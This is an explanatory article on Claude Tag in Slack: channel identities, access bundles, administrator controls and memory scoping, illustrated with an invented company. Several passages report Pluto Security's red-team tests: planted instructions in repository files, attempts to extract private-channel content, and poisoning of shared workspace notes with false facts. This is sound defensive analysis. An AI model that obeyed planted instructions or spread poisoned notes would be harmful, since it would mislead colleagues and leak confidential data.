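# Claude Tag in Slack: Channel Identities, Administrator Controls and Company Data

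## Claude Tag and its identities in Slack

Claude Tag is Anthropic's AI model Claude working inside Slack, the workplace messaging service. When someone in a Slack channel types @Claude with a request, Claude carries it out using the company tools an administrator has connected, then posts the result for everyone in the channel to read. Anthropic released the product on June 23, 2026 to customers on its two business plans, Team and Enterprise. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), presented it as the start of an evolution of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and reported that an internal version was already creating 65% of the company's product team's code.

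Claude Tag is still in beta in December 2026. Anthropic's current overview, *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, is labeled "Public Beta", and its *Release notes* (2026) list the June launch but no general release through November 12. Some launch-day coverage, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* (2026), used the phrase "research preview", but Anthropic called it a beta. Individual plans do not include Claude Tag. It is still available only in Slack, although Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, said at launch that Anthropic was aiming for other platforms within weeks, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026).

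At launch Claude Tag ran on one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Now different threads may run on different models. Members can ask for a different model in a thread, or make one the default for a channel if an administrator has not blocked such changes. The footer of each reply shows which model wrote it. The options include Opus and Sonnet models, from a list that Anthropic manages and each customer can shorten. Anthropic's instructions use Opus 5.5, released on September 22, as their example. A channel can also follow a model family, so that new threads automatically start on the newest model in that family.

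### An invented company and its Slack

Pellworth, an invented company that makes heating controls, serves as the example here. It pays for the Enterprise plan because some of the administrator controls are available only on that plan. It has one workspace, which is a company's or division's own Slack, with its channels and members. Its #data-eng and #analytics channels are public, so any full member of the workspace can normally join them. #legal is private, so people need an invitation to join. A direct message, or DM, is a conversation outside the channels, in this case between one employee and Claude. A group DM is the same but with several people. Guests are people, usually from outside the company, whom Slack's administrators admit only to chosen channels. Anthropic turns off Claude's search of the workspace in any channel that includes guests, and a separate setting governs how Claude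 works there.

The three people who matter most are Ines, an Owner; Tomas, an engineer who works in #data-eng; and Ruth, an analyst with no access to the company's code repositories.

Owner is a role in Pellworth's Claude organization, the company's account with Anthropic, and is separate from any role in Slack. Ines had to be an Owner to set up Claude Tag. She sent "@Claude connect" in Slack, received a pairing code and entered it on Anthropic's settings page. Admin is a less powerful role in the same organization and does not by itself allow someone to do that setup. On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can delegate much of the later work to a "Claude Tag admin", Anthropic's term for someone whose custom role includes permission to manage Claude's access and edit workspace and channel settings. Below, "member" means anyone in the Slack channel. Tomas and Ruth can tag Claude in a channel without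 a paid Claude seat, unless Ines limits its use to people in the Claude organization or to certain roles within it.

### From the mention to the reply

Suppose Tomas writes in #data-eng, "@Claude why did last night's data load fail?" Claude's continuing work in one place is called a session, and the message goes first to the channel's own session. That session answers simple questions directly, but this one needs investigation, so it opens a thread under Tomas's message and starts a second session there. The thread gets a sandbox, a temporary isolated computer on Anthropic's infrastructure where Claude can read files and write and run code. Another thread in #data-eng would get its own sandbox, and the two threads' sessions would not share their state directly.

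Claude's first post in the thread is a checklist, which it edits as it finishes each step. Slack sends no notifications for edits, so the thread can look frozen while Claude is still working. Even with no outside tools connected, Claude can read the thread and the channel's history and search the workspace. If the task also requires data from Pellworth's warehouse, the request leaves the sandbox through Agent Proxy, a network checkpoint that attaches the necessary credential.

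Ruth, who has joined #data-eng, replies in the thread that the failure also emptied one of her sales tables. Claude includes this in the work in progress, although she did not start the task or type @Claude, because anyone in the channel can redirect a running session. Claude then posts the result in the thread as an answer, a chart, a document or, for code, usually a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for engineers to review. A few minutes later Anthropic's system releases the sandbox. The thread and Anthropic's transcript of the session remain, so when Tomas returns on Thursday with a follow-up, the same session resumes in a fresh sandbox. Claude can also go through these steps with nobody present, in a routine, which is a task it runs on a schedule or in response to an event.

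### Why Claude does not use the asker's account

Every request to the warehouse or to GitHub, the service that holds Pellworth's code, uses an account whose permissions determine what the request can read or change. In the example, that account could have been Tomas's or Ruth's.

The earlier Claude in Slack, which Claude Tag replaced, worked that way. Each person linked a Claude account, and Claude answered as that person, using that person's connectors (links to outside services). The old app also did less than Claude Tag. It started a new session for each request and had no memory or scheduled work, according to the comparison in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Migrate from the earlier Claude in Slack*.

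Administrators had 30 days to opt in to the replacement, and *Claude Tag Lands in Slack, and Project Teams Get an AI* (Law, 2026) gave August 3 as the old app's retirement date. The old app is now gone, and mentioning @Claude in a channel still on the old setting produces either a notice or no reply, according to Anthropic. The Slack app and the @Claude handle stayed the same, but no data moved across. The new version starts with no access of its own to outside systems, so in a channel where Claude once worked on code through Tomas's GitHub link, it can't do so again until an administrator grants the channel access to a repository. Anthropic notes that subscribers to the individual Pro and Max plans still use Claude Code in Slack, the per-user programming tool.

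In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, Noah Zweben of the Claude Code team gives two reasons for the change. First, several people steer the agent at once. In his example, three engineers and a product manager are debugging together in a channel, and no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to apply. Second, the agent keeps working after the person who asked has logged off. Agents now schedule their own later work and respond to events, and Zweben says the length of task they can reliably finish alone doubles roughly every four months.

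The point about logging off is the weaker of the two on its own. Anthropic runs scheduled tasks in Claude Code under an individual user's account, so Claude can evidently act as a user who is away. The point is stronger in a shared channel. A routine that Tomas sets up serves everyone in #data-eng, and under the old model it would have kept using his permissions for colleagues who lack them.

I think the argument from shared steering doesn't need that support. When Tomas and Ruth both give instructions in one thread, Claude would let Ruth use Tomas's access to the code if it acted as him, and could leave the job half done if it acted as her.

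Under Anthropic's alternative, which it calls agent identity, Claude acts through its own accounts rather than those of the person asking. These are service accounts, meaning accounts in a company system that belong to a program. Claude's Slack messages come from the Claude app, its pull requests come from the Claude GitHub App, and it reaches Pellworth's warehouse through an account that Ines set up for it. Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* describes this as "not a borrowed login". As an exception, Claude can now use a member's personal connectors in a channel for her own task, once she allows it.

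With agent identity, Ruth can still use Claude to read code she cannot open herself. If an administrator has granted #data-eng access to a repository, she can ask Claude in that channel to read it, which Zweben acknowledges is unusual. Under the old model, the access a request got depended on who sent it. Now an administrator sets that access for the channel beforehand, so the same request gets the same access whether Tomas or Ruth sends it. Access is also simpler to withdraw, because revoking the identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was in use.

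### Which identity answers where

Each private channel has its own identity. The public channels in a workspace share the workspace's identity. A one-to-one DM normally runs on the member's own Claude account. Pellworth therefore has the following identities.

| Where someone writes to Claude | What Claude acts under | What pays for the work |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| #data-eng | The workspace identity | Pellworth's usage balance |
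| #analytics | The same workspace identity | Pellworth's usage balance |
| #legal | An identity of its own | Pellworth's usage balance |
| A group DM | Claude's service accounts, with the connections set for the workspace and the organization | Pellworth's usage balance |
| A one-to-one DM | The member's own Claude account | The member's seat |

There are a few exceptions. A member who has not connected a Claude account can still send Claude a DM for a limited time, at the organization's expense. Pull requests are another exception, because the Claude GitHub App now authors them even when the request came in a DM, although Claude can work only with repositories connected on the sender's own account. Both the pull request rule and group DMs are recent. In July, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, a pull request requested in a DM carried the user's name, and group DMs were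 not available. An Owner can switch DMs off for the whole organization.

In an interview with Nolan (2026) for *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, Wu recommended DMs for very sensitive material such as personnel data. The rule partly explains this advice, because when Ruth sends a DM, Claude can reach only what her own accounts can reach, and her colleagues in the channels do not see the exchange.

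Pellworth's three channels have two identities between them. The launch coverage would probably have led a reader to expect a different number. TechFinitive's *Introducing Slack's newest team member* described each version of Claude as unique to its channel, which would make three. Nolan described a single identity open to all members of a company, which would make one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate* (2026) also described one identity for the company, but added that teams can set up others for other projects. The Next Web came closer, describing a single identity for everyone in a given channel and saying that administrators decide which channels each identity covers, but it too left out the difference between public and private channels.

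Anthropic's wording probably contributes to this. The launch post describes one Claude within a given channel, but it also describes setup as creating "separate Claude identities for different uses", with sales and engineering as the example. That phrase suggests that identities are divided by purpose, when the division actually follows Slack's distinction between public and private channels. If Ines wants #data-eng and #analytics to have distinct identities, at least one of them has to be private, even if they do different work.

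Elsewhere Anthropic writes of "one identity for the team", where "identity" seems to mean the whole set of service accounts, as opposed to employees' accounts. In the rule, it means a compartment with its own access and memory. Both uses are reasonable, but the number of identities depends on which one is meant.

Members can't tell the identities apart on screen because Claude's name, handle and picture are the same everywhere in Slack. As of the July version of Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag*, no setting changes them. Ruth's best option is to ask, "@Claude what can you access from this channel?"

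The same question may get different answers in #data-eng and #analytics, even though the channels share an identity. Each public channel keeps its own memory notes in addition to those shared across the workspace, and Claude's access can also differ by channel. Anthropic's help article describes three levels of access: the organization, the workspace with all its public channels, and the private channel, which can add to what it inherits. According to the current documentation, however, an administrator can attach connectors and repositories to any single channel, public or private. Ines can therefore give Claude access to the code repositories in #data-eng but not in #analytics. Ruth could still join #data-eng whenever she likes and ask about the code there, but she would need an invitation to #legal before she could use what Claude can reach in that channel.

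## Setting up access for a legal channel and an engineering channel

Ines first connects Pellworth's Slack to its Claude organization and turns on Claude Tag. She then sets up accounts for Claude in the company's other systems and decides which channels may use them. In this example, she makes a mistake in the second step.

### Pairing the workspace

Only a Slack workspace admin can use the "@Claude connect" command. Ines is both a workspace admin and an Owner. When two different people hold these roles, Anthropic's *Set up Claude Tag* advises them to be online together, because the pairing code works once and expires after 15 minutes. According to the same page, some customers cannot use Claude Tag, including any with a Zero Data Retention agreement, because it has to store channel memory and session transcripts.

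Pairing covers the whole workspace, but Claude doesn't answer anyone until Ines completes a launch step, where she chooses at least one public channel for it to join. She picks #data-eng and #analytics. Since #legal is private, someone there has to type "/invite @Claude". After that, people can tag Claude in any channel it has joined.

Administrators used to choose the scope of Claude's access during setup. Pluto Security, a company that sells workspace security products, tested Claude Tag in July 2026 and found that the setup dialog preselected "Whole workspace (Recommended)", with "Specific channel" as the alternative. It objected that the easiest path let too many channels use powerful credentials. In September, Anthropic still offered the same choice and recommended "Entire workspace".

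Setup no longer offers a choice of channels and turns Claude on for the whole workspace. An Owner who wants Claude in only a few channels has to turn off "Respond in all channels" afterwards, then turn the chosen channels back on one at a time. Some organizations have only a single on-or-off switch, so they can't limit Claude to particular channels.

Pairing alone is now less risky, though, because setup no longer asks for company credentials. The broad default Pluto worried about now applies on the page where administrators add connectors. According to Anthropic, the first credential added there for a service is enabled in every workspace and channel as soon as the administrator saves it.

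### Building the bundles

Ines creates an email address for Claude, invites it into each tool as she would a new employee, and generates a key from the resulting account. Anthropic recommends giving each account the narrowest role that covers the work, and read-only access where the tool offers it. A connector has no setting to limit Claude to particular folders or projects, so Claude can reach whatever its account can reach. For the legal team's contracts, Ines therefore makes a second Google account for Claude and shares only the contracts and company handbook folders in Google Drive with it.

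She then groups the connectors into access bundles. An access bundle is a named set of connectors, allowed hosts, code repositories, plugins and instructions. (A plugin is a package of reusable directions for a tool or a process.) Ines makes three bundles and follows Anthropic's advice to name each one after what it grants:

- "handbook-read" covers the handbook folder, through Claude's main Google account. She attaches it to all of Slack.
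- "contracts-read" covers the contracts and handbook folders, through the second Google account. She attaches it to #legal.
- "warehouse-read" covers the data warehouse, through a read-only account. She attaches it to #data-eng and #analytics.

A new bundle applies nowhere until she picks a place for it, so she can finish narrowing the credentials before anyone can use them.

She can set the scope to all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. Pellworth has only one workspace, so the two wider scopes cover the same channels today. If it later buys a company and pairs that company's Slack too, anything attached to all of Slack will also apply there.

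An Owner can also attach a bundle by channel name. For example, a rule for "inc-*" gives an incident-response bundle to every channel whose name starts with "inc-", and Claude automatically joins new public channels that match. Anyone who can rename a channel can bring it under the rule or remove it, so Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials out of broad patterns.

Claude uses the Claude GitHub App to access GitHub, so it needs no separate account there. On the GitHub settings page, Ines selects "Every repository" in the row for all of Slack and confirms. She only wants to spare Tomas's team from requesting repositories one by one, but according to Anthropic, the option also covers repositories that the company creates later.

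### Why the code reaches #legal

In a channel, Claude can use the access administrators have attached to that channel, to its workspace and to all of Slack. A narrower scope can add to the access from wider scopes but can't remove any of it. However, if more than one scope has a credential for the same host (service address), Claude uses only the one from the narrowest scope, according to Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access*. The channel's credential takes precedence over the workspace's, which takes precedence over the one for all of Slack.

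In #legal, two bundles include a Google Drive credential, and Claude uses the one attached to the channel. If that credential expires and Google rejects it, Claude doesn't try the company-wide account. Claude then can't read the handbook in #legal, though it can still answer the same question in #analytics. This is also why Ines had to share the handbook with the second account. Otherwise, #legal would have lost access to the handbook when she gave it access to the contracts.

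A refused request can't go through under another account with different permissions, which is inconvenient but makes access easier to predict. Anthropic advises against setting up two credentials for one host at the same scope, because administrators can't set the order in which Claude uses them, which makes access less predictable.

Repositories and plugins have no such exception. A channel gets every repository from every bundle or grant that applies to it, so the narrow bundle on #legal doesn't keep the code out. Zweben gives the impression that it does by writing, in an article for Anthropic, that Claude in a legal channel can't reach code "that wasn't granted there". That is true only if "there" includes everything the channel inherits. Pluto Security warned that an all-repositories grant at the top level can reach a channel that the administrator meant to keep narrow.

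The table shows what Pellworth's settings let Claude reach in each channel, apart from Slack itself and the web.

| Channel | Before the correction | After the correction |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| #legal | Contracts, handbook, every repository | Contracts, handbook |
| #data-eng | Handbook, warehouse, every repository | Handbook, warehouse, two data repositories |
| #analytics | Handbook, warehouse, every repository | Handbook, warehouse |

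The mistake let anyone in #legal ask Claude to read the source code of Pellworth's heating controls or propose a change to it. Group DMs inherited access to the repositories too. The mistake didn't give engineers access to the contracts, because no other channel inherits from #legal.

Another risk comes from a repository's instruction files, which Claude loads when it copies the repository into its sandbox. Someone who can edit one of those files could try to influence a session that also has access to contracts. In Pluto's tests, Claude refused the harmful instructions the testers planted in such a file, but Pluto cautioned that different wording might succeed.

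Ines can find the error on the #legal settings page, which lists everything the channel can access and where each item comes from. She can't remove the repositories there, so she has to go back to the GitHub page, take "Every repository" off the row for all of Slack, and add #data-eng with only the two repositories Tomas's team needs. She should then test #legal in a new thread, because access changes take full effect only in new threads. Claude may still be able to copy public GitHub repositories, which need no grant.

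Pellworth's mistake is easy to make, and until recently an Owner could make it just by following the setup steps. In September, Claude could still access any repository granted during setup from every channel it was in. A company that set up Claude Tag then should check whether that grant is still in place.

### Why an instruction would not have fixed it

Ines could instead have left the grant unchanged and written an instruction for #legal: "Do not open code repositories." Administrators can write standing instructions for all of Slack, for a workspace, and for a channel, and Claude reads them joined together in that order. A bundle can also include instructions, which apply wherever the bundle does.

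Claude would probably have obeyed an instruction not to use the code, but it would still have had access to the code. Anthropic says that Claude reads these instructions before the conversation and that they take priority in practice. However, it calls them "guidance, not an enforced guardrail" and tells administrators to block actions with access controls.

The people in #legal could also have changed the instruction. By default, any channel member who belongs to the Claude organization can edit the channel's instructions through the "Configure" link under Claude's replies. Ines can block these edits for one channel, for a workspace or for all of Slack. The block also stops members from changing the channel's default model or whether Claude joins in without being tagged.

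Joining the instructions doesn't resolve conflicts between them. If the Slack-wide instructions call for short answers and the #legal instructions call for full ones, Claude reads both. Instructions are better suited to conventions, such as where to file a ticket, than to prohibitions. New instructions apply immediately in new threads, but existing threads keep the old ones.

### Who can change what

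On the Team plan, Owners administer Claude Tag. On Enterprise, an Owner can share this work with a Claude Tag admin or with a channel manager, who can set up Claude only in assigned channels. The table is based on Anthropic's current rules and related setup pages.

| Change | Owner | Claude Tag admin | Channel manager | Admin or channel member |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Pair a workspace | Yes | No | No | No |
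| Create bundles and choose where they apply | Yes | Yes | No, but can manage credentials and plugins in the channel's own bundle | No |
| Attach a bundle by channel name | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grant repositories | Yes | Yes | Only those they administer on GitHub | No |
| Edit instructions | At any scope | For workspaces and channels | For assigned channels | For their own channels, unless blocked |
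| Switch Claude off in a channel | Yes | Yes | No | No |

As the last column shows, the built-in Admin role now gives no more control over Claude Tag than channel membership does. In July, Admins could still edit the credentials and allowed hosts in a bundle, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*.

Delegation also has risks. A Claude Tag admin can attach a bundle to all of Slack, and so could repeat Ines's mistake. A channel manager can delete certain cloud credentials that an Owner added to the channel's bundle, but can't restore them.

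Ordinary members can't give Claude new credentials or repositories of its own. Unless Ines has blocked member edits, they can ask it to add a plugin from the company's library, which it does after someone in the channel confirms.

### Generous access or a narrow start

Anthropic and Pluto give different advice on how much to connect at first. In Zweben's article, Anthropic reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start and trim it later. The reasoning is that each connected system makes the others more useful. For example, Claude can trace a customer's complaint to the software release that caused it if it can read the ticket tracker, release history and error logs, but not if it can read only one of them.

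The evidence for this is Anthropic's experience of using its own product, which it charges others to use, and the article gives no figures. The article's closing advice to administrators is more cautious, which is to start with a baseline in a few channels, read the audit trail, and then add access "one deliberate grant at a time".

Pluto Security recommends minimal baseline access across Slack, read-only accounts wherever they are enough, and access to named repositories instead of whole GitHub organizations. It also recommends keeping powerful connectors in private channels with few members, since everyone in a channel can use whatever administrators have attached to it. The other main reason it gives for limiting access is that Claude reads material that outsiders may have written, such as tickets and web pages. Claude resisted the attacks Pluto tried, but Pluto expects some attack to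 work eventually and wants narrow access to limit the damage. Pluto also has a commercial interest, since it sells security for this kind of AI use.

Anthropic and Pluto disagree more about write access than about read access. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* covers six kinds of tool. It recommends read-only access for four of them (documents, data warehouses, monitoring, and sales and customer systems) and write access only for the other two, code and issue trackers. Pluto would give Claude write access to code only in channels that need it.

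Pluto has the better argument about the baseline, because missing access is easier to notice than unnecessary access. If #analytics lacks a connector it needs, Ruth finds out the first time Claude can't do a task, and she can ask Ines for it. Nobody has a reason to check whether #legal has access it doesn't need, because everything works normally. Zweben's point about combining systems is still a good reason to connect several read-only tools in the channels that use them, but it doesn't require attaching those tools to all of Slack.

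Pellworth's corrected setup roughly follows this approach. In #data-eng, Claude can access both the warehouse and two repositories, so it can trace a failed data load to a code change. The setup still falls short of Pluto's advice in one respect, because #data-eng is public.

### Taking access away

The simplest way to remove Claude from a channel is to type "/remove @Claude" there. Claude can then no longer read or post in the channel. Members can use this command unless Slack's administrators have restricted it. Members can also invite Claude back, which restores its access.

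To keep Claude out of a channel, Ines or a Claude Tag admin turns it off on the channel's settings page. Claude then stops responding there even if someone invites it again, and anyone who mentions it gets a notice that it is disabled. Removing Claude or turning it off doesn't change its credentials, so turning it off in #analytics doesn't affect what it can do with the warehouse in #data-eng.

The "Remove this scope" option deletes the channel's stored data, but Claude keeps answering in the channel with whatever access it inherits if it is still on for the workspace. Anthropic advises removing Claude from the channel first.

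Ines can withdraw some of Claude's access without removing it from a channel. If she detaches a bundle from the channel, the change takes full effect only in new threads, because running threads keep the plugins and instructions they started with. Editing the credential is faster. If she limits the warehouse credential to fewer kinds of request, Agent Proxy starts applying the new limit within about a minute in both existing and new threads, according to Anthropic. Pluto had warned in a July guide that replacing or removing a connection did not affect threads already running.

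Deleting a bundle revokes its credentials everywhere it applied, although running sessions may keep a revoked credential for what Anthropic describes only as "a short window". An Owner or a Claude Tag admin can delete a bundle, but only an Owner can delete one that is part of a channel-name rule. Claude's memory, routines and transcripts remain after the bundle is deleted.

If Ines deletes a credential, the access Claude loses depends on what else applies in the channel. Deleting "warehouse-read" removes Claude's access to the warehouse in both #data-eng and #analytics. If she deletes "contracts-read", Claude in #legal can no longer read the contracts but can still read the handbook, because it goes back to the company-wide Google account that the channel's own credential had replaced.

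Ines can stop Claude everywhere, including in direct messages, by turning off "Enable Claude Tag in Slack" at the top of the settings page. If only one system is at risk, she can disable Claude's account in that system without affecting any employee's account. Once that system stops accepting the key, it rejects Claude's requests, even from a thread that is still running.

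## A fact learned in one channel and asked for in another

Suppose Pellworth's contract with its valve supplier ends on March 31. Tomas knows because his team has to shut down the supplier's stock feed that day, and he has discussed it with Claude in #data-eng. Ruth, who is forecasting spring production, hasn't heard. She asks Claude in #analytics which suppliers the company will have in April.

The access bundles don't determine whether Claude tells her about the contract, because Claude also keeps notes from its work and can read much of the company's Slack. The notes and the messages have different rules.

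### Channel notes and workspace notes

Claude organizes its notes by place and not by person. Channel notes hold what matters in one channel, such as its conventions, its decisions and who is responsible for what. Workspace notes hold what applies across the whole workspace. These are Anthropic's current rules for the two kinds:

| Where Claude is working | Notes it reads | Notes it can add to |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
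| A public channel (#data-eng, #analytics) | That channel's notes and the workspace notes | That channel's notes and the workspace notes |
| A private channel (#legal) | That channel's notes and the workspace notes | That channel's notes only |

If Tomas writes "@Claude remember for this channel: the valve supplier's contract ends March 31" in #data-eng, Claude saves the date in that channel's notes, which it doesn't read when Ruth asks for the date in #analytics. If he asks Claude to remember it for the whole workspace, Claude also has the date in #analytics and #legal.

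Claude also saves facts on its own while it works, and then it has to choose the kind of note itself. Anthropic explains what each kind is for, but not how Claude decides in unclear cases, such as the end of a supply contract, which came up in an engineering channel but affects the whole company. The separation of notes between public channels therefore depends partly on Claude's judgment each time it saves something. This isn't true in #legal, because Claude can't add to the workspace notes from there.

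Members can save details from a document by attaching the file and naming what Claude should remember. Claude keeps those details but not the file. Members can also save instructions, such as "reports go out as tables", which apply to everyone's threads in the channel. Anthropic recommends short entries because long ones crowd out other entries.

Even if nobody saved a note, Claude can read the transcripts of earlier sessions in the same channel. It can't search their full text, so Tomas's colleagues would have to give it a topic or a rough date.

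Claude keeps separate notes for each one-to-one DM and each workspace. If Ines lets Claude answer in a channel with guests under the "Channel only" setting, Claude uses only that channel's notes while a guest is present, according to Anthropic. The same limit applies in a Slack Connect channel, which two companies share.

### What Claude can find in Slack itself

Ruth may get the answer even if Tomas saved the date only for #data-eng. His message is still in a public channel, and Claude can search public channels by keyword, including ones it has never joined. Anthropic compares this to a person searching Slack, and Ruth could have found the message herself that way.

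Anthropic tells Slack administrators that Claude can read a channel's full history only if someone has added it to that channel. Claude is already in #data-eng, so from #analytics Ruth could ask it to go through what the engineers have said there about suppliers this month. In a public channel it hasn't joined, Claude could find individual messages by keyword but couldn't read the whole discussion.

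Notes and messages are separate, so removing one doesn't remove the other. If Tomas tells Claude to forget the date, Claude may still find his original message the next time Ruth asks.

Ines can narrow the search with the "Channels Claude can search" setting. By default, Claude can search all public channels, and the alternative limits it to the channels it is in. She can set this for all of Slack, for a workspace or for one channel, and the most specific setting applies. Anthropic suggests that most organizations keep the default, since the narrower search can miss context that people expect Claude to have. The narrower search would still cover Tomas's message, because Claude is in #data-eng. Neither option adds private channels to the search.

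Search also weakens the separation Ines created with her bundles. Claude can read two code repositories in #data-eng and none in #analytics. But when it explains some of that code in a #data-eng thread, the explanation is a message in a public channel, and Claude can find it for Ruth. Anthropic acknowledges the general point: "Isolating a credential doesn't isolate what Claude knows."

If Tomas asks in #data-eng, Claude can also post a summary in #analytics or any other public channel it belongs to in the workspace. Anthropic says a line under each such message names the channel it came from and the person Claude posted it for.

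### When only #legal knows

Now suppose only the lawyers know about the contract, and Tomas doesn't. One of them asks Claude in #legal to draft the notice to the supplier, and Claude may save the end date in its notes for that channel. When Ruth asks her question in #analytics, Claude can't find the date, because it doesn't read the #legal notes there and its search leaves out private channels. Claude also won't post in another channel when someone in #legal asks it to, and nobody in another channel can make it post in #legal.

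In Zweben's article, Anthropic makes the promise without exceptions: what Claude learns in a private channel "never appears in the wider workspace".

Pluto Security tested this boundary in July 2026, in a live Slack workspace that it controlled. Someone who was not in a private channel asked Claude from another channel to summarize it, and Claude replied that it couldn't find the channel. When a member of the private channel asked from outside it, Claude also refused. The testers tried reading the history directly, searching the workspace, asking Claude what it remembered and giving it the channel's internal ID. None of this worked, although Claude read the channel normally when someone asked inside it. Pluto also had Claude save a made-up fact in a private channel, and the fact did not appear in a public one.

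The member's request failed, even though that person was entitled to read the channel, because the answer would have been visible to people who weren't. So even a lawyer at Pellworth who is a member of #legal has to ask there if she wants Claude to look up the end date.

Pluto ran these small tests in a single workspace and doesn't say how many times it repeated each attempt. Claude's replies can vary between attempts, so a few failures to get at a private channel can't rule out a later success. But Pluto sells workspace security and had more to gain from finding a leak than from reporting that the boundary held. Its result also agrees with the rule Anthropic published at the time and still publishes.

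People can still take the fact out of #legal. The lawyer could tell Ruth. If the lawyer has a Claude account in Pellworth's organization, she could also share a web page that Claude had published for #legal. Anthropic lets channel members share such a page with another channel that they and Claude are both in, even a public one. Ines can turn off sharing with the whole organization, but members can still share a page with another channel.

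### A planted fact in two public channels

Pluto got the opposite result between public channels. A tester had Claude save a harmless made-up fact in one public channel. Someone who had never been a member of that channel then asked about it in another public channel. Claude repeated the fact word for word and linked to the original message.

Later, the testers asked an open-ended question that didn't mention the planted fact. Claude brought up the fact anyway and added that other people had asked about it recently. At Pellworth, Ruth might hear about the contract without asking. She might also hear that colleagues had been asking about the valve supplier, and she could learn almost as much from that as from the news of the contract.

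The testers also asked Claude to save a value they described as an access code. Claude refused and warned that team memory is shared. It saved the value only after they presented it as not sensitive. The refusal would help someone about to store a password by mistake, but it is much less help if nothing in the request shows that the value is a password.

One successful attempt is enough to show that a fact could cross between public channels, so the small scale matters less here than it did for private ones. It is less certain how the fact crossed. Pluto attributes it to shared memory, but Claude could also have found the fact by keyword search, because a request to remember something is itself a Slack message, and messages in public channels are searchable. The link to the original message fits either explanation, and Pluto doesn't report ruling out search. Shared memory better explains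 the later, unprompted mention, since nobody had supplied a keyword to search for.

### What has changed since July

Anthropic documented the sharing that Pluto observed. The July version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that memory from public channels was shared across the workspace automatically, so a decision recorded in one was available in another. Claude could label a note as belonging to one public channel, but it kept the note in the same store as the shared ones. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, also from July, said that if Claude cited something from a channel where a member had never used it, Claude was reading workspace memory. Pluto says that none of its findings involved bypassing a control that was supposed to hold.

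In its launch announcement, a few weeks before the July design, Anthropic promised that a sales team's Claude would not share what it remembered with the engineers' Claude. Under the July design, that was true only if the sales team worked in a private channel.

Each public channel now has its own notes, which Claude reads only in that channel, and only the workspace notes are shared. This arrangement seems to have begun after August. The August version of Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* said that when a public channel became private, new sessions would start saving to the channel's own memory store, which suggests that public channels didn't yet have separate stores.

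Pluto's published tests predate the new design, so some of the results may no longer hold:

- **A fact crossing between public channels.** This should no longer happen through memory if Claude saves the fact as a channel note. It can still happen if Claude saves a workspace note, or if it finds the original message by searching.
- **Claude volunteering the fact.** In another channel, this is now less likely for a channel note, but still possible for a workspace note.
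- **Claude's description of where a note applies.** In July, Claude told a tester that a note was "available for future threads in this channel" when people could retrieve it across the workspace. The same words would now be accurate for a channel note.
- **The refusal to store an access code.** The new design has no direct bearing on this. It was the model's own behavior, and a channel may now run on a different model from the one Pluto tested.

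The private-channel results should still hold, because the rule against saving from a private channel to the workspace notes is the same as in July.

The broad sharing in the July design had a purpose. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends sharing context with every person and agent inside a security boundary. People and agents both find it hard to judge item by item what they may share and with whom, and a few clear workspace-level boundaries spare them the decision. An agent that can read decisions from team meetings also won't suggest a project the company has already put aside. At Pellworth, Ruth's forecast would be better if Claude knew about the contract.

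The argument is good for information that everyone in the company may see, and Anthropic's newer design keeps most of that information available. Channel notes in a public channel aren't confidential, since anyone who joins can ask for them and Claude can search the messages they came from. Keeping the notes separate mostly stops one team's conventions from turning up in another team's work. If the lawyers need the contract to stay confidential, they need a private channel. Pluto Security's hardening guide, *Securing Claude Tag*, also recommends private channels for anything sensitive that Claude should remember, and it advises companies to keep Claude out of channels with personal or confidential data.

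### False facts in shared notes

The rule that protects #legal keeps its facts out of the workspace notes, but Claude still reads those notes in #legal, including any that are false.

Suppose someone in a public channel tells Claude, "Remember for the whole workspace: the valve supplier has extended our contract to June." By default, any employee can make such a request. If the claim is false and Claude saves it, every later session in the workspace may start from the wrong date.

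Pluto warns that Claude would repeat a plausible false statement of this kind to other people as if it were authoritative, and its guide calls such poisoning "viable". The tests partly support this, since a planted fact persisted and Claude repeated it to someone else, but the fact was a harmless marker. Pluto doesn't describe a case in which Claude relied on a false note to do a task, or one in which it had a better source that contradicted the note.

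In #legal, Claude can open the contract in Google Drive and may notice that the dates conflict. In #analytics, it can't open the contracts, so Ruth's forecast could include three months of valves that won't arrive. She can guard against this by asking Claude in the thread where the date came from. In Pluto's test, the reply linked to the original message, and a similar link would show Ruth who made the statement.

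Honest mistakes can do the same damage. If the supplier really does extend the contract in February, Tomas's correct note becomes false. Anthropic warns that entries only a few weeks old can describe an owner, a repository or a convention that no longer exists. It recommends asking Claude to review the channel's notes regularly and suggests a weekly routine. The review should catch entries that conflict with something Claude can read, but it is less likely to catch a plausible wrong date in a channel where Claude has nothing to compare it with.

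Under "Channel only", a guest can also have Claude read out or change the channel's notes, but not the workspace notes. People from another company can do the same in a Slack Connect channel once Pellworth has turned Claude on there. If Pellworth shared #data-eng with the valve supplier and allowed Claude to answer, the supplier's staff could ask what Claude remembers and learn that Pellworth plans to let the contract end. Claude doesn't answer in channels with guests or in Slack Connect channels by default, and Anthropic advises checking a channel's memory files before sharing the channel.

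A document that Claude reads might also contain an attacker's hidden instruction to save a false note, but a member of the workspace can ask Claude directly to save one.

### Inspecting and correcting the notes

Anyone in #data-eng can ask, "@Claude what do you remember about this channel?" and then tell Claude to correct or forget an entry. Nobody has to approve the change, so mistakes are easy to fix, but a member can also replace a true entry with a false one.

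Workspace notes are probably harder to correct from a private channel. Anthropic says anyone in a channel can correct memory by talking to Claude there, but also that Claude can't add to the workspace notes from a private channel. A lawyer who notices the false June date in #legal would probably have to ask for the correction in a public channel, or ask Ines to make it.

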